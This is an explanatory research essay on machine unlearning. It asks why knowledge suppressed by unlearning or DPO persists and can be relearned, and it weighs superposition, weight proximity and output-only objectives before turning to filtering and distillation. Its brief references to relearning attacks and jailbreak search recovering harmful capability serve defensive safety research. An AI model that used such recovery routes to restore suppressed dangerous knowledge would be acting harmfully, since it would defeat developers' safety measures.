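Researchers usually judge unlearning successful if the unlearned model gives the same answers as a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) shows why that agreement may not last.

Suppose both models multiply their last-layer activations $\phi(x)$ by a matrix of output weights. One training step of size η on example $x_i$, changing only those output weights, changes the output for another input *x* by

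$$-\eta\,\big(\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)\big)\,g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the output for $x_i$. The two models give the same answers, so they have the same $g_i$. They continue to agree after every such step only if the inner products between inputs are also the same, and these are the inner products that CKA compares.

Suppose the activation vectors for two forgotten facts have an inner product of 0.8 in the unlearned model but only 0.1 in the retrained one. Teaching each model one of the facts then moves the answer about the other fact eight times as far in the unlearned model as in the retrained one. A simple explanation of relearning is therefore that unlearning changes the output weights but leaves the forgotten facts with similar activations. This explanation doesn't require superposition, since the activations could be similar because the facts share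 a topic or a sentence structure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), which studies how harmless fine-tuning can bring back forgotten content, identifies syntax as the hidden cause.

#### A feature that appears only after deletion

Dolgova and colleagues also prove that unlearning can require a model to learn something new. In their example, each input has a shortcut that always predicts the label, and two measurements whose signs matter only in combination. The label is positive when the signs match in the data to be kept, and when they differ in the data to be deleted.

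Let ε be the share of the data to be deleted. The researchers scale the measurements by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in the kept data and by $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ in the deleted data. On average, the label multiplied by the product of the two measurements is therefore

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon \;-\; \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon) = 0$$

The two groups cancel exactly, so a network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. Without the deleted group, the combination of signs becomes informative, and a network retrained for long enough relies on it almost entirely, even if ε is tiny.

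Common unlearning methods do not easily reproduce this change. One method trains the model on random labels for the deleted data. If ε is 1%, this leaves the shortcut about 50 times as strong as the new feature, whereas retraining drives that ratio to zero. Gradient ascent reaches the right balance, but it can take nearly as long as retraining.

The example is contrived, because with ε at 1% the measurements have to be about ten times larger in the deleted data for the groups to cancel. But its three features are perpendicular in three dimensions, so it shows that unlearning can end up with the wrong features even when none of them overlap.

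Dolgova and colleagues removed 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer, using each of eight unlearning methods. They kept each model's features fixed and trained a new output layer to recognise flowers. A model retrained without those classes reached 90.3% accuracy, while the models produced by unlearning ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%. Models that lacked more of the retrained model's features generally did worse. For one of the methods, adding the missing features back closed most of the gap, while adding random ones did not. These experiments used image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

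The unlearned model closest to the retrained model on this test was also very close to the original model, and its features still made the deleted classes easy to relearn. Other methods changed the features a lot without bringing them closer to those of the retrained model. Persistence is therefore only one way for unlearning to fail, and a method that avoids persistence may damage something else.

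### Explanations that do not need superposition

Preference training and unlearning both leave a model close to its original weights. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why DPO bypasses toxic neurons instead of changing them, since DPO measures progress relative to the original model and discourages large departures from it. On this view, suppressed knowledge persists because training hasn't moved the weights far enough. Dolgova and colleagues cite Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), who relate relearning to how far the unlearned model's weights are from the original ones. But distance alone can't be enough to prevent recovery, because gradient ascent can badly damage a model and still leave it able to recover.

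Training also rewards a model only for its output. For a better answer $y_+$ and a worse answer $y_-$, DPO minimises $-\log \sigma(m)$, where σ is now the logistic function and

$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}$$

Here π and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to an answer, and β is a constant. The formula doesn't include the activations, so a model that still represents toxicity but keeps it out of its answers scores as well as one that no longer represents it. The gradient also shrinks quickly, because it is proportional to $1-\sigma(m)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.007 once *m* reaches 5.

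A model may also store the same knowledge in several places, and unlearning may block only some of them. The success of indirect questions in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* fits this explanation. So does *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which argues for the importance of the minor components of a model's representations, which are the directions in which its activations vary least. Adding a method that targets these components reduced later recovery of the knowledge, even among models that had initially forgotten it equally well.

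These explanations are compatible, and together they could account for most of the evidence without any overlap between features, but they do not rule out superposition. Overlap could be one reason why small changes are easier than removal, although in the toy networks it also favoured removing an unwanted feature.

The case for superposition would be stronger if it could predict which knowledge returns after unlearning. It implies that, of two equally well-known facts, the one that overlaps more with useful features should survive unlearning better. The other explanations give no particular reason to expect this. Researchers could test the prediction by estimating these overlaps before unlearning and then checking which facts come back. This may be difficult, since *Measure, Don't Optimize* failed to predict results for individual facts, but it measured accessibility rather than overlap.

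### Filtering the data or starting again

If knowledge persists because training only hides it, one remedy is to filter unwanted material out of the data before training begins. Under every explanation, this should work better than suppression because there is no hidden knowledge to recover, so we would learn little about superposition from its success. A good test of the filtering itself would be whether the model needs as much training to acquire the missing knowledge as it would to learn any new subject of similar difficulty.

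Filtering training data can make models less capable, and it works only on what the filter catches. Li, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Longpre and colleagues (2023), in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. In their own experiments, the model trained on filtered text still produced toxic output, and the jailbreak search succeeded against it almost as often as against the model trained on data that included 4chan, so removing rude posts evidently does little to stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

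Filtering training data is in tension with the finding that toxic data makes toxicity easier to suppress. Whether to filter probably depends on the threat. A model that needs to recognise insults in order to avoid them may benefit from seeing some. For dangerous technical knowledge, a clean representation that is easy to suppress offers little protection if someone with access to the weights can undo the suppression.

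Distillation is a remedy for models that have already learned the unwanted material. The developer first applies standard unlearning, then trains a new network with random starting weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs. This should remove the knowledge if it persists because unlearning leaves the weights close to the original. It should also help if the knowledge persists because unlearning targets only outputs, since the new network is trained on those outputs and not on what remains inside the old model. The experiments on subliminal learning give this approach some support, because hidden traits usually failed to pass between models with different starting weights.

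The superposition account makes a less optimistic prediction. In the toy example with two features on one axis, silencing feature B's output didn't stop B from interfering with A. When A is 0.5, its output is 0.5 if B is absent but zero if B is 0.8. A new network that copied these outputs exactly would have to detect B to lower A's output at the right times, so it would learn the feature that the developer wanted to remove. If A and B had perpendicular directions, B wouldn't affect A's output, and the new network could copy that output without detecting B.

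A trace like this might be too faint to matter in a large model, and the new network can't learn it if the unwanted material never appears in the text used for distillation. But researchers could use it to tell the explanations apart. They could distil an unlearned model on text that includes the material, then compare how quickly the new network relearns different facts. Facts whose representations overlapped most with useful ones in the old model should return fastest if overlap matters, but that overlap should make no difference if persistence comes only from staying close to the original weights.
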